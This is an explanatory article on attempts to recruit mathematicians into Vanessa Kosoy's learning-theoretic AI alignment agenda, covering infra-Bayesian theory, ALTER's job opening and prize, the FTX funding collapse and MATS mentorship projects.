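# Recruiting mathematicians into learning-theoretic AI alignment

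## The learning-theoretic agenda and the researchers it needs

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend. Vanessa Kosoy, who has a mathematics degree and a long career in software, first described it in 2018. She wants to develop a general mathematical theory of learning agents and use it to prove, under stated assumptions, that a particular AI design will act on its user's values. Since about 2020, Kosoy and a handful of organisations have tried to recruit more mathematicians to the programme through a job opening, a prize, mentorship schemes, courses and a small research group.

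### What the agenda sets out to prove

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) compares the proof of alignment she hopes for to a security proof in cryptography. Cryptographers prove a protocol secure within a model, or base its security on a well-supported conjecture. Any remaining doubt is about whether the assumptions hold in practice, since a user may still choose their birthday as a password. A proof of alignment would likewise leave engineers to check that the real system meets the model's assumptions, and Kosoy expects that work to draw on physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. She considers this a much better position than relying on a chain of informal arguments, any of which may depend on an unstated assumption.

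Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* (2023) contains her plainest explanation of why she would not rely on experiments alone. Kosoy argues that trends in today's systems may later break, and that researchers cannot predict the break without a theory. Climate scientists can forecast warming because physics explains why carbon dioxide traps heat, whereas AI researchers, on her account, have at best correlations. Trial and error also stops working if the first failure is a global catastrophe. She still wants experiments, and hopes that theorists and experimenters will eventually set each other's questions, but she thinks theory has fallen behind.

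The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its world, gives simpler programs more weight, updates on what it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run it, because some of those programs never halt and no algorithm can tell which. Kosoy groups the model's faults under five problems. First, a usable theory has to work with limited computing power. Second, it needs guarantees for the particular world an agent lives in, whereas AIXI is optimal only on average over many imagined worlds. Third, it must allow an agent to care about things it cannot observe directly, such as the number of people with malaria. Fourth, it must drop what she calls Cartesian privilege, which is AIXI's practice of rating a hypothesis as simple if it gives a short account of the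 agent's own inputs. Physicists look instead for simple laws of nature, which may give very complicated accounts of what lands on a retina. Fifth, the theory should identify which physical systems are agents and what they want.

Kosoy lists 18 research directions under these problems. She also sketches an alignment protocol called Physicalist Superimitation (since renamed Computational Superimitation). An AI following it would identify its user among the computations the universe is running, infer what that user values, and pursue it. The protocol is informal, and she calls the case for the general theory much more robust than the case for this application, so a recruit would mostly work on foundations.

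### Regret and realizability

Learning theory is the mathematics of what a learner can find out from data or interaction, and how fast. One of its simplest models of decision-making is the multi-armed bandit, of which Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives the textbook version. On each round an agent picks one of several arms and receives a reward between −1 and 1. Each arm has its own fixed distribution of rewards, which the agent does not know. Regret measures what this ignorance costs over N rounds:

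Regret = N × (expected reward of the best arm) − (expected total reward of the agent)

A regret bound is a proven limit on regret. A standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", always picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the arm's average so far plus a margin that shrinks with each trial. The agent then either does well or learns that the estimate was too optimistic. With K arms, the regret of UCB stays below 8√(K·N·ln N) + 3K. For two arms, this limits the average loss to about 0.34 a round over 10,000 rounds and about 0.04 over a million. The average loss tends to zero, and in that sense the agent learns which arm is best. No method can do much better across all environments, because for every method some environment forces a regret of at least √(K·N)/10.

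Results of this kind usually rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), an introduction to Kosoy's approach, illustrates what happens without it. A learner watches a sequence of coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed, unknown bias. If it does, the learner's forecasts converge on the true bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecasts settle at one half, which misses the pattern but is tolerable. But if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner never improves. At the end of each block, it gives odds of nearly two to one to the outcome that won't appear at all in the next block.

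Realizability almost certainly fails for an agent acting in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the computational complexity of the world far exceeds that of any agent inside it. Other agents add a further difficulty, because if Alice and Bob each simulate the other, neither simulation finishes. A reader of the 2025 introduction objected that a learner can identify a hypothesis without being able to simulate it. Take two candidate functions on graphs, one giving the size of the largest set of mutually connected points and the other the size of the largest set of unconnected ones. Both are intractable to compute in general, but a learner can tell them apart by asking for the value on a single fully connected graph. A reply in the same thread granted the example but called it contrived. Preserving realizability would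 require a class of hypotheses that a learner can feasibly learn and that also contains an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right about open-ended environments, though the objection shows that computational complexity alone does not determine what a learner can learn.

Academic researchers have other ways to relax the assumption. Some bounds add a penalty that grows with the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy note that these bounds typically need a hypothesis that fits well everywhere, whereas real approximations tend to break down outside particular regions. Other work lets an adversary change the environment between episodes, which often makes the learning problem intractable.

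### Credal sets and a two-armed example

Kosoy and Alexander Appel started instead from imprecise probability, a branch of decision theory. They let a hypothesis be a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions used when no single distribution is well justified. (Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.) A hypothesis can then specify some things and leave others open. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast of conversations with alignment researchers, Kosoy gave the example of an endless string of bits in which every second bit is zero. The credal set contains every distribution that makes those bits zero, whatever it implies about the other bits, which may even be uncomputable. The theory she and Appel built on such sets is called infra-Bayesianism.

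Suppose that arm A pays between 0.4 and 0.6 and arm B between 0.3 and 0.9, and that on every round an adversary who remembers all earlier rounds chooses the exact value. A Bayesian who was certain that each payment is a fresh, even draw from its range would expect 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B, and would go on playing B however badly it paid. Against a hostile adversary that earns 0.3 a round. An infra-Bayesian agent rates each arm by its worst case over the credal set, 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, and takes the arm whose worst case is better. This is the maximin rule, and it picks out A. Regret over T rounds then counts against the value that the rule guarantees:

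Regret = T × 0.4 − (expected total reward), for the adversary that makes this largest

An agent that always plays A has zero regret. One that always plays B can fall short of the benchmark by 0.1 a round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds, and one that chooses between the arms by tossing a fair coin can fall short by half as much. If the adversary is generous, the agent that plays A ends above the benchmark, and the reward of 0.9 that B might have given is not counted when calculating regret.

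So far the agent has nothing to learn, because it knows both ranges. It has something to learn once it holds several hypotheses of this type. Suppose we add a second one, on which B never pays less than 0.8. If the second hypothesis is true, so is the first, because its wider range contains the narrower one, and an agent with low regret against both must average about 0.8 or more. It therefore has to try B now and then, losing up to 0.1 a round if the second hypothesis is false, and go back to A if B's payments drop. More generally, Appel and Kosoy state that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis. This removes much of the worry that worst-case reasoning makes an agent too timid.

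Whether maximin is the correct rule is still open to argument. Work on adversarial reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards) more often measures regret against the best action in hindsight, which would count B's missed 0.9 as regret. Appel and Kosoy prefer the maximin benchmark because, by an earlier theorem, regret against the hindsight benchmark must grow exponentially with episode length in some environments. In a later review of her 2023 overview, Kosoy mentions a conjecture, which she does not claim to have proved, that would derive the maximin rule from axioms and answer much of the doubt.

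The pair used the same worst-case rule to treat Newcomb's problem formally. In this puzzle, a near-perfect predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it predicts that the player will not also take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. The agent's hypothesis allows any prediction but assigns infinite reward if the prediction is false. A false prediction can then never be the worst case, so the agent plans as though the predictor were right and takes only the first box. Kosoy told AXRP that the method fails in a version with transparent boxes, where the outcome depends on what the player would do in a situation that never arises. She had two fixes and called both a little hacky.

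### Who was doing the work

Around 2020 the published work on infra-Bayesianism came from two people, Kosoy and Appel. Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had looked for mathematical foundations for alignment since before the deep-learning boom. She had spent more than 15 years in software engineering, much of it on computer vision, and had begun alignment research in her spare time before MIRI offered to pay for some of it. Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, had already written a paper with her in 2016, which is included in Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023). They also wrote the follow-up on agents as part of the physical world, which is the subject of AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

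Kosoy and Appel published the theory in late 2020 as a sequence of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Filan said in the 2021 interview that it might become a paper someday. Kosoy expected the first paper to cover the basics and prove regret bounds for simple settings such as bandits. Her bandit results came out as her thesis in May 2024, and her joint paper with Appel followed in 2025.

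The posts required a lot of mathematics. If an agent uses credal sets alone and updates every distribution in the set on new evidence, it may abandon its own earlier plan. A plan made in advance can hedge between two possible futures, but once one of them has arrived, the naive update discards the other. Kosoy and Appel fixed this by attaching two numbers to each distribution, one for how likely the present branch had been and one for the value at stake in the branches that did not occur. They call the resulting objects infradistributions. A newcomer needed measure theory, convex analysis (including a duality between convex sets and concave functions) and some functional analysis to follow the construction, on top of reinforcement-learning theory. Other parts of the agenda drew on computational complexity, algorithmic information theory, game theory and category theory. Few people outside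 mathematics and theoretical computer science departments have that background, and people in those departments had little reason to look for new theorems on a discussion forum.

### Kosoy's case for more researchers

Nate Soares of MIRI argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that extra people add little to a programme that somebody else is already running. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replies that this is not true of her programme, which has many "shovel-ready" problems that people can work on in parallel. Its research directions support her claim to a fair extent. One is to find a regret bound for an agent that must discover which features of its history matter, which is a problem in classical reinforcement-learning theory. Another concerns the computational complexity of learning in her bandit setting. A third is the conjecture that players in a repeated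 game who respond almost optimally, with a little noise, will end up cooperating. A specialist in any one of these could start without mastering the other two.

Events since publication give the claim some support but also complicate it. A commenter found that a conjecture about inferring an agent's goals was false as stated, and Kosoy accepted the correction, so an outsider had improved the agenda after about an afternoon's reading. She also added notes to two research directions after learning of academic work she had not known. The object she had proposed for the feature-discovery problem already existed in the literature under another name, and Dylan Foster and colleagues had made significant progress on a general measure of how hard a reinforcement-learning problem is. Academics can therefore do this kind of work, and some were already doing it for their own reasons. The agenda was short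 of people who would choose its problems because they bear on alignment, and who would later help merge separate results into one theory. Kosoy acknowledges that this merging will be necessary, and it is much harder to divide among researchers.

She thought progress was good per hour of work but small in total, with most of the task still ahead, and in 2023 she planned to put considerable effort into recruitment. She told Petillo that the main bottleneck was the number of people working on the theory. In her later review, she wrote that there are more open problems than researchers, so the main constraint is the number of "(competent)" researchers. A recruitment scheme may therefore attract dozens of applicants without adding any competent researchers.

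The argument also depends on how much time is left. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected dangerous AI to be several decades off, while MIRI had turned towards public outreach and policy because its leaders thought there was too little time to finish a theory. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, one reader rated theoretical work in the AIXI tradition below agendas that would have AI systems do alignment research. But another asked who was working out what all those automated researchers should do, and suggested Kosoy's problems. If the second reader is right, a few more mathematicians now would be worth having even if machines later did most of the proving, since somebody has to pose the questions and judge whether a theorem is relevant to alignment.

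### Counting recruits

There are four reasonable standards for saying that a recruitment attempt "produced a researcher". A person is interested if they apply for a post, sign up for a course or send in a solution to an open problem. The commenter with the counterexample met this first standard. A person is trained if they have completed a course or a period of supervised work on the agenda, and employed if they have a salary or a grant to work on it beyond the training itself. The fourth and strictest standard is that they are still working on it two years later.

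Two years is not long for this subject. Kosoy's bandit results took more than three years to go from a plan mentioned in an interview to a finished thesis, so a scholar who leaves after a few months may have had time only to learn the definitions and write up one result. People who leave the LTA for another branch of alignment are a loss to it but still help the field, and they count here as trained. Foster and his colleagues do not count at any stage, although their work advanced one of the 18 directions further than most recruits could hope to.

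## ALTER's job opening and its 50,000-dollar prize, 2022 to 2023

In April 2022 Kosoy advertised for a mathematician to work with her full-time on the agenda. The employer was the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a new Israeli charity with David Manheim as its director and Kosoy on its board. She set out the terms in ALTER's *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, through its regranting programme, which let people outside the fund direct some of its grants.

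### The search for a mathematician

Candidates needed a record of mathematical research that included original, non-trivial theorems. Kosoy expected most of them to have a doctorate in theoretical computer science, mathematics or theoretical physics, though she did not require one. Knowledge of learning theory, algorithmic information theory, computational complexity or functional analysis would help. The researcher could live almost anywhere, and could pick any open problem in the agenda or propose another that Kosoy considered important enough. She expected the researcher to produce results "with minimal or no guidance".

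The salary ran from 60,000 to 180,000 dollars a year, depending on the candidate's record. Kosoy said she chose the range by looking at what American academics earn across all ranks. ALTER wanted the researcher to write up results for academic venues, informal ones such as the Alignment Forum, or both, but it would rate the work by its estimated effect on AI risk rather than by the usual measures of academic publication. Anyone hoping to return to a university later would have had to consider this, since a university would count publications. The job had no fixed term. According to one reply in the comments, it would last until somebody solved alignment or the AI apocalypse came, unless one side was unhappy or the funding ran out.

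Several commenters were keen but underqualified. One had a bachelor's degree in mathematics and was working on a master's in computer science. Another had a mathematics degree, a master's in data science and no publications. ALTER replied that the job was for people "already able to contribute at a very high level", and offered to talk separately about financial support or further training. A reader who asked how to prepare for such work was told to start with the infra-Bayesian posts and, after mastering them, to help write problem sets for other learners.

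Somebody else asked who would be the ideal hire. The answer was "I dunno, maybe Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis?" Balcan is a leading learning theorist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Daskalakis, at MIT, is known for work on how hard it is to compute the equilibrium of a game. One commenter asked whether anyone had contacted them. This commenter thought the salary was high enough for any academic to take the call, and that an endowment might persuade a professor's laboratory to work on the problems. The professors could at least recommend students.

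Another commenter doubted that the salary was so attractive. This commenter was confident that both professors earned at least 150,000 dollars, thought 200,000 more likely, and pointed out that both also had tenure and access to the world's best graduate students. If the guess of 200,000 was right, even the top of ALTER's scale meant a 10 percent pay cut, for a job that depended on grants. More modest suggestions in the thread were that professors might pass some of the problems on to their students, or work on them part-time, since the right person part-time could achieve more than the wrong person full-time. Nobody reported having approached either professor.

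ALTER matched academic salaries but could not offer tenure, so its offer was most attractive to people who did not yet have a permanent post. Recent doctoral graduates and postdoctoral researchers might well have known the relevant theorems, but few would have known the research agenda. They would have had to learn it largely from forum posts, with little help, before proving anything new.

### Vadim Weinstein and the FTX grant

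ALTER hired the mathematician Vadim Weinstein. In January 2023 it reported that he was working with Kosoy and that it was excited about potential progress, but by then funding for his job was in doubt. FTX had gone bankrupt in November 2022. In an interview for eJewishPhilanthropy's *How FTX’s implosion is costing Israel’s effective altruism movement*, Manheim said ALTER was already treating its FTX donation as a loss, because it was unwilling to use money that could compensate the fraud's victims. The donation was about as large as ALTER's annual budget. ALTER's bank also blocked it from receiving money from international organisations, which delayed grants it had won from other funders.

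The article describes the donation as money for adding iodine to Israeli table salt, another of ALTER's projects. The donation may have paid for several things, but it certainly paid for the mathematician. Kosoy had credited the FTX programme in the job advertisement, and in January ALTER was looking to replace what it called Weinstein's "grant from FTX".

In June 2023 ALTER (2023) wrote, under the heading of challenges and missteps, that its first hire for the agenda had been "not as successful as hoped". It did not explain what had gone wrong, and neither of its two updates so far that year mentions a theorem or paper from his work. Kosoy planned to give future researchers more interaction and guidance, and to hire people only once she understood what they concretely intended to do. ALTER also wanted a research manager, a position it called critical, but had no money for one.

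Those changes moved away from the 2022 advertisement, which had offered a free choice of problems and asked for results with little or no guidance. Kosoy evidently concluded that she had asked for too much independence. The case is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it concerns one person whose funding became uncertain within months after he was hired. It is still the only account the employer gave of why the first hire disappointed.

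ALTER eventually reached a settlement with the FTX estate that allowed it to return only the money it had not spent or committed before the bankruptcy. ALTER said in December 2023 that it had spent or committed roughly a third of the original grant by the time of the bankruptcy. EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* puts ALTER's total from the Future Fund at 320,000 dollars. If the settlement covered that whole sum, ALTER had spent or committed about 107,000 dollars and returned about 213,000.

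### Gergely Szucs's post

The other researcher whom Kosoy's supporters hired in this period, Gergely Szucs, took a different job from the one advertised in 2022. By June 2023 ALTER had been promised new money from a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides which of them directs the whole sum. ALTER was also looking for a researcher to replace its first hire. By December a separate project in the United States, independent of ALTER but supported by it, was managing the money for the additional researcher and had hired Szucs. The American organisation Ashgro was the project's fiscal sponsor, providing the legal and financial home that a small project lacks. Szucs therefore had a different employer and source of funds from Weinstein.

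According to ALTER, Szucs was finishing a project in infra-Bayesian physicalism, the part of the theory that treats agents as part of the physical world. He tentatively planned to work next on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, possibly using the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of a problem's difficulty that Dylan Foster and his colleagues had developed in academic learning theory. The plan would have brought his work close to that of university researchers.

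The physicalism project was almost certainly *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which came out in early 2024 under the username Yegreg ("Gergely" backwards without the "l"). Physicists agree on how to calculate the probabilities of measurements in quantum mechanics but disagree about what exists between measurements. In one interpretation, particles always have definite positions, while in another, the theory describes a set of alternative histories. This disagreement is a problem for an agent that cares about the state of the world. Goals that refer to the positions of particles may mean nothing in a theory without them, and the agent may make different choices depending on how the same physics is described.

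Infra-Bayesian physicalism offers a way around this. The agent starts with joint beliefs about the physical world and the results of computations. From these it derives beliefs about which computations the universe is running. If the agent's goals refer to those computations, it can keep the same goals when its theory of physics changes. Szucs's post applies the idea to quantum mechanics, with examples and theorems, although he calls the framework "somewhat tentative". He credits Kosoy with the question that inspired the work, several of its core ideas, feedback and mentorship. The second hire therefore got the closer supervision that ALTER had promised after the first, and he finished a piece of mathematics. The supervision also took up the time of Kosoy, whose research the new recruits were supposed to extend.

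In July 2025 ALTER announced that Szucs had decided to leave "to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment". He had been in the job for at most about two years. Appel and Kosoy wrote the paper on regret bounds that appeared that year. Nothing in ALTER's account suggests that Szucs left over money, and Kosoy's team, by then a separate organisation, had just received new support.

### A prize as a hiring test

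Kosoy had started a second search before FTX failed. On 17 September 2022, on behalf of ALTER, she announced a prize of 50,000 dollars for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. She wrote that her "foremost reason" for organising it was to hire people. ALTER would consider a winning author for a research post like the one it had advertised in April, but it did not guarantee anyone a job. If a team won, ALTER would consider at least one member and quite likely all of them, depending on its finances.

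While a job applicant's past theorems show an ability to do research in some other field, a good prize entry would show that the person could pick up learning-theoretic alignment and prove something new in it, before ALTER had paid any salary. For that reason ALTER promised contestants no mentorship. Kosoy said one advantage of the process was that it identified researchers who could work with minimal guidance. She did expect to be available to comment on well-written research proposals, and she and Appel often answered technical questions on a Discord server.

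Most of the eligible topics were selected from the job advertisement. One was a definition of intelligence from algorithmic information theory. Roughly, it rates an agent by how unlikely a randomly generated program would be to achieve the same goal equally well. Contestants could study the definition itself or use it to build models of value learning, in which an AI infers what a person wants. They could also work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, on infra-Bayesian logic, or on agents that can run programs on a computer in their environment.

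Two more topics concerned games. For the first, contestants could study learning agents in population games, where many players meet repeatedly, and ask whether infra-Bayesianism helps with the "grain-of-truth problem". A Bayesian player can count on learning to predict the others only if it gave some weight to their true strategies at the start. The problem is a version of the difficulty with Alice and Bob, who cannot both simulate each other. The second topic, new since April, covered Kosoy's conjectures about how cooperation arises in repeated games.

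The last topic, reinforcement learning with traps, gives a good idea of how hard the problems were. A trap is a change that the agent cannot reverse. Suppose that an agent must choose between two doors and then live with its choice for N rounds. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 on every round and the right door to nothing. In the other possible world, the doors are swapped. The agent has no way of telling beforehand which world it is in. If it picks the left door with probability p, then its expected regret is

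(1 − p) × N in the first world, and p × N in the second.

At least one of these is N/2 or more, whatever the value of p. So in the worse of the two worlds, the average loss per round is at least one half, however long the agent plays. Regret bounds are possible in bandit problems because the player can give up on a bad arm, but traps make the usual goal of learning theory impossible to achieve.

An agent could instead choose the policy that does best on average across the worlds it considers possible. Finding that policy is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Kosoy suggested that contestants could study how hard the problem remains when the agent has only a fixed, finite memory, or study agents that start from a policy already known to be safe and improve on it. Either would be a reasonable research project for a specialist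 in computational complexity or reinforcement learning.

A winning entry had to contain a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or a new and unexpected definition with "an array of natural properties". ALTER gave four examples of known work that would have qualified when it was new. These included two theorems from Kosoy's work on rewards that an agent cannot observe directly, and the central definition of infra-Bayesian physicalism together with the theorems about it. All four were by Kosoy or Appel, so ALTER was asking outsiders to match the best results of the theory's two creators within about a year.

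Kosoy would first choose three finalists. Kosoy, Appel, Daniel Filan (the host of AXRP) and the alignment researcher Adam Shimi would then each score them from 0 to 4. If no entry reached 12 points out of 16, an average of 3 per judge, ALTER would keep the money. An entry could reach 12 with a 0 from one judge if the other three gave it full marks, but not if two judges gave it 1 each.

### One submission

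The first commenter praised the long deadline. Another reader was excited about the prize but felt "far from good enough" to contribute. Somebody later asked where to find the entries and was told that ALTER had received none so far. After the contest closed, another reader asked whether it was true that nobody had entered. The reply on ALTER's announcement was that there had been "exactly one submission", which was not good enough to win the prize.

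That short reply made the result public. ALTER did not mention the prize in its December 2023 update, and the rules did not allow the scores to be published. It is unclear whether the full panel scored the entry or Kosoy rejected it at the first stage. Nobody won the prize or was hired through its fast track to a job.

The entry was almost certainly by a writer known as Lorxus, whose post *My submission to the ALTER Prize* is listed under *Infra-Bayesianism* on the Alignment Forum with a date close to the deadline. Lorxus, a self-described mathematician, had already written a technical account of infra-Bayesianism of about 12,000 words, and had invited comments on it as well as job offers. So the prize did attract someone who knew some of the theory and wanted to work in the field, but it offered nothing to entrants who didn't win the full award.

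Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *AI alignment prize winners and next round* that an earlier contest received more than 40 entries in two months. The organisers had planned to give away 5,000 dollars but raised this to 15,000, which they divided among six winners. The contest covered alignment research in general, and a good entry did not have to contain a hard theorem. ALTER offered more than three times as much money, allowed a year, and received one entry, so the size of its prize can hardly have been what kept people away.

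The rules caused some of the shortage. They barred ALTER's employees and board members, as well as the judges. This was fair, but it excluded Kosoy, Appel and anyone ALTER had already hired, who made up most of the people then capable of writing a strong entry. Everyone else had to learn the subject first, and for the first seven months they had no up-to-date overview. Kosoy had warned in the 2022 advertisement that the existing overview was not very current on open problems, and she did not publish *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* until April 2023. In it she wrote that people were confused about why she was asking these questions, and that she kept having to explain it in private conversations. Contestants who waited for the new overview had a little over five months left.

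Entering was also a considerable financial risk, because a mathematician might spend most of a year on an entry and earn nothing. Even the full 50,000 dollars was less than the lowest salary in ALTER's advertisement. Academics whose research already fit would have risked much less, because ALTER accepted work that they had also submitted to a journal or conference. But they had to hear of the prize first, and Kosoy had announced it on the same forums, where few academics were likely to look.

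The rules also excluded smaller contributions. In 2023 a reader found a counterexample to one of Kosoy's conjectures. The topic was eligible, but the result would probably not have counted as a difficult theorem. Kosoy had argued that the agenda contained many problems that people could start working on immediately, yet she designed the prize to reward only people who had already finished a substantial piece of that work. By June 2023, with four months of the contest remaining, she had decided that her next employee would need more guidance than the first, but the contest was still aimed at people who needed hardly any.

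### ALTER's prize for Israeli research

In 2025 ALTER and the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence (IAAI) set up another prize, the Israeli AI Safety Research Prize. It is an annual award for safety research done in Israel and has no connection to Kosoy's agenda. ALTER recruited the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson and the AI researchers Reuth Mirsky and Sarah Keren to carry out the final review. The four judges in 2022 had all come from the alignment community.

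IAAI lists a winner and two honourable mentions for 2025, with 13 authors in total. The winning paper, by Yonatan Slutzky, Yotam Alexander, Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen, is about state space models, a type of neural network for processing sequences. Many settings of such a network may fit the training data equally well, and training tends to favour some of them over others. The paper examines how an attacker can interfere with that tendency using training examples that are all correctly labelled. It is theoretical machine learning research by academics and is closer to Kosoy's field than the other two papers, which concern language models' refusals and their awareness of information security. None of the three is on a topic from the 2022 list.

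Entrants for a prize like this are much easier to find, because researchers can submit what they have already written for their own reasons. That also makes the prize a poor test of recruitment. It may encourage someone to choose a safety topic next time, but the 2025 winners did not have to change direction to win. ALTER (2026) says the prize is meant to create an incentive for safety research in Israel and make that research more visible, and does not mention hiring the winners.

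ALTER met its first AI safety fellow, Ram Rachum, at an AI safety conference it held in 2022 at the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel. During his fellowship, which ended in 2023, he studied cooperation among several AI agents, helped run a conference on disobedience in AI, and had a paper accepted at an academic conference on multi-agent systems. His subject was close to the population games on Kosoy's list, but he was not working on her agenda.

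## The MATS mentorship streams, 2022 to 2024

ALTER wrote its job advertisement and prize rules for people who could do research on the agenda with little help. Kosoy also took on people who still had to learn it, through MATS (originally SERI MATS), a mentorship programme for new alignment researchers. Its participants, called scholars, spend a few months on a research project under a mentor, and MATS calls each mentor's group a stream. Gergely Szucs, whom Kosoy's supporters later hired, first worked with her as a scholar.

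### The two cohorts

Kosoy mentored scholars in two winters, and the cohort names are confusing because each winter spans two calendar years. The cohort she called "Winter 2022" belongs to 2022–23, because its scholars were publishing their work in February 2023 and later. The cohort she called "Winter 2023", which others call "Winter 2024", belongs to 2023–24, because she advertised it after the war that began in October 2023 had made her postpone a separate plan to bring interns to Israel.

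Three scholars from the first winter are known from their published work: Szucs, David Matolcsi and a writer who uses the name harfe. Viktoria Malyasova was probably a fourth. She published a post on population games, a topic on Kosoy's prize list, in March 2023, when the other scholars were writing up their projects. Hanna Gabor is the only scholar known from the second winter. There may have been others who published nothing.

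The dates below come from GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong. GreaterWrong's list of posts on infra-Bayesianism includes nearly everything the scholars are known to have written.

| Winter | Author | Post | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Szucs | Non-Unitary Quantum Logic | February 2023 |
| 2022–23 | Matolcsi | A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism | February 2023 |
| 2022–23 | Matolcsi | Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism | February 2023 |
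| 2022–23 (probably) | Malyasova | Fixed points in mortal population games | March 2023 |
| 2022–23 | Szucs and harfe | Infra-Bayesian Logic | July 2023 |
| 2023–24 | Gabor | Infra-Bayesian haggling | May 2024 |

In late 2023 Kosoy wrote that the most impressive work from the first cohort was still unpublished. She may have meant Szucs's long post on quantum mechanics, which was published in February 2024.

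### Selection and supervision

Kosoy joined the second round at the last moment, too late to be in MATS's original announcement. MATS's *Agent Foundations* listed her requirements for applicants. Ideal candidates had proved difficult original theorems, could turn a vague idea into rigorous mathematics, and could fill gaps in their knowledge from the literature. They also knew the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis, and could write in a crisp academic style. Knowledge of complexity theory, statistical learning theory, control theory, game theory or category theory was a bonus.

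On paper, the stream was about as demanding as the full-time mathematician job ALTER had advertised. ALTER had listed functional analysis among the subjects that would help, while MATS made it part of the ideal background for a training place. MATS was describing "ideal candidates", which left some room for people who fell short, but the stream was clearly meant for mathematicians who were new to the agenda, not for beginners in mathematics.

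Applicants also had to solve a set of at least three mathematical problems. After the deadline, one reader asked Kosoy how she had intended people to approach them. The reader could probably have written tedious proofs for the first and third, without learning much of general use, but had no method for the second, and wondered what skill the problems tested. Such a test gives a mentor some evidence that a CV can't, and it takes applicants far less time than the months of unpaid work that ALTER's prize required.

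Supervision consisted of a weekly one-hour group video meeting, a shared Slack workspace where Kosoy usually replied within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts. Over three months, the meetings would add up to about a dozen hours, shared by everyone in the stream. Kosoy also gave lectures for scholars and published recordings of them in October 2024. Teaching several people at once through the stream took fairly little of her time, but the scholars had to do most of their learning on their own.

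### A logic for credal sets

Szucs and harfe worked on a language for hypotheses. An agent that learns about a complicated world needs to build large hypotheses from small ones, as a logician builds long statements from short ones with "and", "or" and "for every". Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, so an obvious way to start is to define "and" as the intersection of two sets and "or" as their union, plus the mixtures needed to keep the result convex.

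If one hypothesis allows a coin's chance of landing heads to be anything from 0.2 to 0.5 and another allows anything from 0.4 to 0.8, then "and" gives 0.4 to 0.5 and "or" gives 0.2 to 0.8. But "or" sometimes includes values that neither hypothesis allowed. For example, combining 0.1–0.2 with 0.7–0.8 gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, which includes a fair coin.

This breaks the rule in ordinary logic that "A and (B or C)" always means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)". If A is the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair, B is the range 0.1–0.2, and C is the range 0.7–0.8, then the first expression leaves the fair coin and the second leaves nothing.

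The language also needs a semantics, a rule that assigns a mathematical object to every expression. Szucs and harfe looked for one in category theory. A category is a collection of objects, such as spaces of a certain type, along with the maps allowed between them. They tried several categories, looking for one in which they could carry out all the logical operations without leaving it.

None of the attempts worked. Such an attempt can run into trouble if the category allows only continuous maps, because a tiny change in a hypothesis can suddenly change the result of "and". For example, the ranges 0–0.5 and 0.5–1 share one point, but if the second range moves up by a thousandth, they share none.

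The project produced a record of failed approaches. Such a record can save the next researcher weeks, but it would not have counted under the rules of ALTER's prize, and few academic journals would publish it.

### Haggling over the prisoner's dilemma

A year later, Gabor's project was about learning to play games against other learners. She expanded a draft by Kosoy into a post for people looking for a research direction within the agenda.

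In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the player who cooperated gets 0. If they play once, defecting is better for each whatever the other does. If they play repeatedly, cooperation can be stable, but so can permanent defection and many other patterns. Standard game theory gives no general reason to expect the better ones. Gabor wanted a learning rule that tended to lead to a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which no player can get more unless another gets less.

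Each player in her model has a finite list of hypotheses about the other. A hypothesis is a small machine that specifies one or more possible replies after each move. One hypothesis might be that the opponent always cooperates, and another that the opponent copies the player's last move. Every list also includes the hypothesis that anything can happen, which no observation can contradict. The player acts on the most rewarding hypothesis it has not ruled out. If the opponent makes a move that this hypothesis does not allow, the player drops it and tries another. This is a version of the UCB rule for bandits, which also chooses optimistically among the possibilities that fit the evidence so far.

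Two such players begin by hoping to exploit each other for 3 a round, so both defect, get 1, and drop the hypothesis. Each may then try the hypothesis that the other will tolerate a defection every second round, which would give the exploiter an average of 2.5. But they can't both get 2.5, because together they never earn more than 4 in a round. At least one player's hypothesis will fail, and that player will have to lower its demand. If both lower their demands at a similar rate, each will end up asking for about 2, which they can get by cooperating.

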